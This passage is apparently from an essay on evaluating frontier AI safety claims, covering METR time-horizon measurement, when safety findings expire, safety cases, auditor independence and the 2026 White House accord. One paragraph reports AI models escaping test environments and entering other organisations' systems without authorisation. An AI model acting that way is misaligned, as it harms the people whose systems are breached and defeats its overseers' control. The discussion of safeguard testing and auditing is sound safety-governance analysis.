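GPT-5 is far ahead in every row, but whether it is 26 or 61 times ahead depends on which tasks METR used. Progress from 2023 onwards also appears faster with the new suite, which gives a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 165 for the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

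Forecasts become hard to score for the same reason. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours but doubted that METR could build the tasks to measure it. Judged by METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, the January forecast looks excellent and the March one far too high. But METR used new tasks to get that figure, and nobody knows what the same models would have scored on an extended version of the old suite.

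### Linking old and new scores

Exam boards face this problem every year and solve it by linking tests. Two tests can share some questions, or some of the same people can take both. The second method is often easier with AI models, because a model doesn't get tired or remember an earlier test.

Suppose two models score 40 and 60 on an old scale and 100 and 130 on a new one. The straight line through those points is

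new score = 1.5 × old score + 40

A third model that took only the old test and scored 50 would then get an estimated 115 on the new scale. In practice, linking uses many models and usually estimates each question's difficulty at the same time, as Epoch's index does.

For the method to work, the models that take both tests should cover the range of interest, because extending the line to a model much stronger than any of them is a guess. The shared questions must also stay equally difficult. If they leak between the two tests, new models will do too well on them, and the link will overstate progress. Questions that every model answers correctly are useless for linking, so an evaluator needs to link the tests before the old one is fully saturated.

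Old models also have to remain available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with its first suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others needed different software. It kept the old estimates for the oldest models and combined them with the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. This is reassuring about the long trend but not very surprising, since the earliest points were identical.

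Even good linking doesn't make the units of a score meaningful. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores can show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because a small gain on a benchmark may be a huge gain in practice or almost none. METR partly addresses this by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. But Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. They suggest publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

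### When a safety finding should expire

An outdated safety finding can leave people relying on protection that no longer exists, whereas an outdated ranking mostly wastes a buyer's money. A claim that a model won't help anyone make a pathogen therefore deserves at least as much care as a chatbot ranking, and Arena's existing rule for unreleased models could serve as a template. A developer that shows an unreleased model early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until people can vote on it again.

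New tools can make a finding obsolete even if the model stays the same. When METR ran its original tasks with different testing software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of the change was luck, but METR found a statistically significant difference in scores for GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's own software made a larger difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A finding that a model can't do something therefore applies only when the model uses the tools the evaluator gave it.

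A finding that a model can do something dangerous lasts longer than a finding that it can't. If a model has broken into a network once, better tools won't make it less able to, but a finding that it can't break in holds only until somebody discovers a better way to use it. With safeguards, even a finding of weakness can go out of date, because a developer can fix a weakness that testers found. A safeguard that held in June may also fail in July when attackers have learned more, so a reassuring result about safeguards should have an expiry date even if the developer changes nothing.

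A full set of METR's measurements takes at least one to two weeks, and METR already can't cover every notable release. If every small update cancelled all earlier findings, evaluators couldn't keep up. A more workable rule would be to state the model version, tools and safeguards that a finding covers, run a short check after small changes, and repeat the full test after large ones. Short checks are imprecise, though. If a model succeeds about half the time and is given 100 new tasks after each change, its score can move by about 14 points through luck alone. Reusing the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, provided they haven't leaked.

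Claims about all of a company's models need an expiry date too, because the company keeps building new ones. Suppose a developer argues that its models would become dangerous only at four times their present time horizon. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, new models would reach that level in about seven months, so an annual safety report would come about five months too late.

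## What do safety claims need that the manifesto does not supply?

Safety reports are forecasts, so they go out of date. A panel that assesses a research group judges articles the group has already published. An evaluator who accepts that a model won't help anyone attack a power grid is predicting what people will later do with the model, and the harm is so rare that there may be no past cases to count. Hicks and her co-authors wrote the Leiden Manifesto with such panels in mind, so it leaves out several things the evaluator needs.

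### The cost of a wrong answer

A hiring committee can turn down a good candidate or appoint a weak one. The two mistakes do roughly similar damage, so the committee can appoint a candidate it thinks is more likely to be good than weak. Ranking AI models is similar, since a buyer who picks the second-best one loses little.

Mistakes about safety are more unequal in their consequences than mistakes in research evaluation. If a developer wrongly holds back a safe model, customers wait, the company loses money, and security teams go without a tool that might have found flaws, but more tests can correct the mistake within weeks. Releasing an unsafe model may be irreversible. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline, because other people can copy it and pass it on.

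Standard decision theory shows how much this matters. If a wrong release costs *C* and a wrong delay costs *D*, releasing is the better bet only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below

*D* / (*C* + *D*)

If a wrong release and a wrong delay are equally harmful, a developer should release a model only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 50%. If a wrong release is 99 times as harmful as a wrong delay, that limit falls to 1%, so a developer who is 95% sure that a model is safe should still hold it back.

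### A safety case for one harm

Engineers in dangerous industries handle such forecasts by writing a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a safety claim is true. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for one harm, cyberattacks. The developer in it argues that the model isn't good enough at hacking to be dangerous, even without safeguards. The developer begins with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until a test can support them. Here is a shortened version, with doubts added for illustration:

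| Part of the case | In this example | A doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | Who decides what is acceptable? |
| Argument: break the claim down | The easiest route to serious harm is a non-expert using the model to break into critical infrastructure | The experts may have missed an easier route |
| Argument: substitute something testable | Anyone who could do that could also solve a set of practice hacking puzzles | Some real systems may be easier to break into than the puzzles |
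| Evidence | Non-experts using the model do worse on the puzzles than a cybersecurity apprentice | An attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did |

Starting with the easiest route saves a lot of work, because a model that can't help with that one probably can't help with harder ones. Goemans and colleagues call doubts about a safety case "defeaters" and want developers to include them in the case, so that readers can see how it might fail.

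The developer has to be very sure of each step. If a case has five steps and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is 77%, assuming the errors are independent. The model might be harmless even if one step is wrong, so 77% isn't the probability that it is safe. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each step, and few people could be that sure that puzzles are a good substitute for a power grid.

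OpenAI could no longer use this argument for GPT-6.2 Astra because the model succeeded against the UK institute's hardest network. A case for that model therefore has to depend on safeguards.

### A case that depends on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its model, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. Testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. Experts estimate how long a novice would keep trying. The developer uses these figures to calculate how much harm novices would do with the model and without it, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

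Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices a year seriously attempt some kind of attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success alone and a 1 in 100 chance with the model's full help. Anyone the safeguards block from getting that help carries on alone. The developer's limit is 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or one every ten years.

| | Successful attacks expected per year | Added by the model |
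|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 10 | 9.9 |
| Safeguards defeat 95% of novices | 0.595 | 0.495 |
| Safeguards defeat 99% of novices | 0.199 | 0.099 |

Safeguards that work 95% of the time sound good but add five times the permitted risk, while 99% is just enough.

The developer also has to react in time. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for how long a developer needs to notice a growing risk and correct it. In this example, if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the model would add about 0.8 attacks in a month, exceeding one year's allowance in under four days and eight years' allowance by the end of the month. Clymer and colleagues anticipate this problem and require the developer to put an upper limit on the harm from such a collapse.

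All these results depend on the figure of 1,000 novices, which in practice would be an expert's estimate. If the true number is 10,000, the result exceeds the limit by a factor of ten even with the better safeguards. Goemans and colleagues prefer a threshold in words because they think numbers would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. The manifesto likewise warns against false precision. But a developer who has only the word "unacceptable" can't tell whether 95% is good enough. The calculation is useful for finding which assumptions matter most, as long as readers treat its result as an estimate.

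### "Paper safety"

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, like safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed a test. Many AI safety cases begin only after the model is finished, so they risk becoming "paper safety", documents that justify a decision the company has already made.

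A safety case that covers only a model's public release would miss incidents that happen during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

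Feakins and colleagues also object to how the cyber template supports its claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The template goes directly to this claim from evidence that the developer will watch for such attacks and respond to them. They are right that an argument is missing. Good monitoring supports the claim that somebody will notice a new kind of attack, which is weaker than the claim that there won't be one.

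Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development, so the objection applies only to bad ones. This is a fair defence of the method, but the person writing the case usually works for a company that wants to release the model. Even a writer who starts early may look harder for evidence that the model is safe than for evidence that it isn't, so somebody else has to look for the latter.

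### Who has to prove it?

Under the manifesto, the weaker the evidence, the less an evaluator may do with it. The letter to Liverpool's vice-chancellor argued that a citation score based on few publications was too unreliable to use against anyone, an argument that protected the staff. If evaluators treated AI developers the same way, a developer could test its model badly and benefit from the resulting uncertainty. The burden of proof for safety claims should therefore be on the developer, and missing evidence should count against release.

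*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if an AI company refuses them access without a good reason. Financial auditors already have a similar rule.

It is harder to say how much proof is enough. Testing alone can't support a claim about very rare failures, because even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP for AI because a possible human extinction would otherwise count as infinitely severe. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP helps only if somebody gives the harm a finite value. It also allows any level of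 risk that is too expensive to reduce, unless a regulator sets an upper limit.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusion. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now every audit of a frontier developer requires some trust in the developer.

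### Who may stop a release?

The manifesto assumes that a hiring committee can reject a candidate, but AI evaluators mostly lack the power to reject a model. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a policy in February 2025 that requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case before a model that needs one becomes generally available. A commentary on the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its new governance section thin and finds that it still relies on internal judgement.

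Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. The company moved away from this commitment in February 2026. The person who led the rewriting admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors didn't, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

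Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers are useful, but neither lets the trust stop a release.

The forum essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if regulations require audits and make companies act on the results, and that evaluations draw effort away from getting such regulations passed. The first claim is too strong, because OpenAI slowed and restricted GPT-6 Astra after its own tests without any such regulation forcing it to. But a company that restricts one model voluntarily can also decide not to restrict the next.

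### After an incident

A safety case makes it easier to learn from an incident because it shows which step was wrong. If a non-expert breaks into a water company with a model's help, the puzzles may have been a bad substitute for real systems, or the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Each fault needs a different fix and may affect other models whose safety cases contain the same step. A developer who had published only a score would know that something had gone wrong, but not what to recheck.

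For this to work, somebody has to report the incident and somebody has to act. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity for months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions this report and a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the hack. A lawsuit can make a company pay for ignoring a warning, but only after the harm has happened.

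### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

The manifesto has no principle on who appoints or pays the evaluator. In research, a funder or employer usually does both, and researchers have to worry that the evaluation will be too harsh. At Liverpool, management chose the measures and staff objected. Because an AI developer usually chooses its own evaluator, the public has to worry that its safety claims will be judged too leniently.

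Companies have also long paid their own financial auditors, whose failures are well known. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from other services to the company as from the audit, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards for auditors and inspect their work.

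Brundage and colleagues want to borrow many of the remedies. A firm that audits a developer shouldn't also sell it advice. People should wait before moving from a developer to its auditor, or the other way. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company and should perhaps sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in finance. Payment must not depend on the verdict. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

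Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small field. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. If a specialist firm audited all six companies that signed the White House accord and earned the same from each, every client would provide almost 17% of its fees. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and ten to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

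By one estimate, only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier models. A long ban on developers' recent employees from auditing would exclude some of the best-qualified people. One proposed compromise is to let them do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

Rules about fees also don't address reviewers' dependence on a company for access, which is less of a problem for financial auditors. METR took no money for its review of Anthropic but still depends on the company for access. A legal right of access would address this better than a limit on fees. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Much of the answer depends on whether a reviewer who criticizes the company can review it again.

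Someone other than the audited company could pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. They recommend more research instead of choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, though they think insurers have a strong financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to find out which is more likely. A levy distributed by a regulator would avoid this problem, provided the regulator also chose the auditors.

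Many of the people behind these proposals would gain from them. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which would all get more work if audits became normal. The Enron scandal is enough evidence for independence, whatever the contributors' motives. But their advice on how many audits the world needs calls for more caution.

### The White House accord

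On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI business, xAI, appeared on the September list). According to Mascellino, the accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
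2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open.

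The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have now accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

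Under these dates, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The standards are also the company's own, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company had met all of them even if they were too weak to prevent serious harm.

In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, one might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

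Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule that favours accredited firms. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN openly acknowledges this interest, saying that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both can be right about the gap and still want it filled in a way that suits them. Being accredited to check a company's paperwork doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a model can help make a pathogen. Desai partly concedes this, saying that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything.

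### Laws, codes and certificates

The European Union has a stronger rule on paper. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent external evaluations, including after release, as Brundage and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. However, a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator is exempt from the evaluation requirement, which may happen often because there are so few evaluators in the world.

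The US state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and neither state requires a regulator to approve a model before release. GovAI notes that the companies' own safety policies served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules.

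To certify a developer under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, an outside firm checks that the developer has a process for assessing risk and follows it. The process may still lead to a bad decision. A developer could record that a model is dangerous, have an authorized manager accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

| Arrangement | What outsiders check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |
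| EU code of practice | The model, if the developer can find a qualified evaluator | Voluntary; Meta and Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No compulsory outside audit | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No approval before release | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management procedures | Voluntary |

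Of these, the EU code comes closest to requiring an outside test of a safety claim. The accord covers more of the company's internal work, because its auditors are supposed to check controls during training, when the recent break-ins began, as well as after release. The developer still finds its own evaluator under both.
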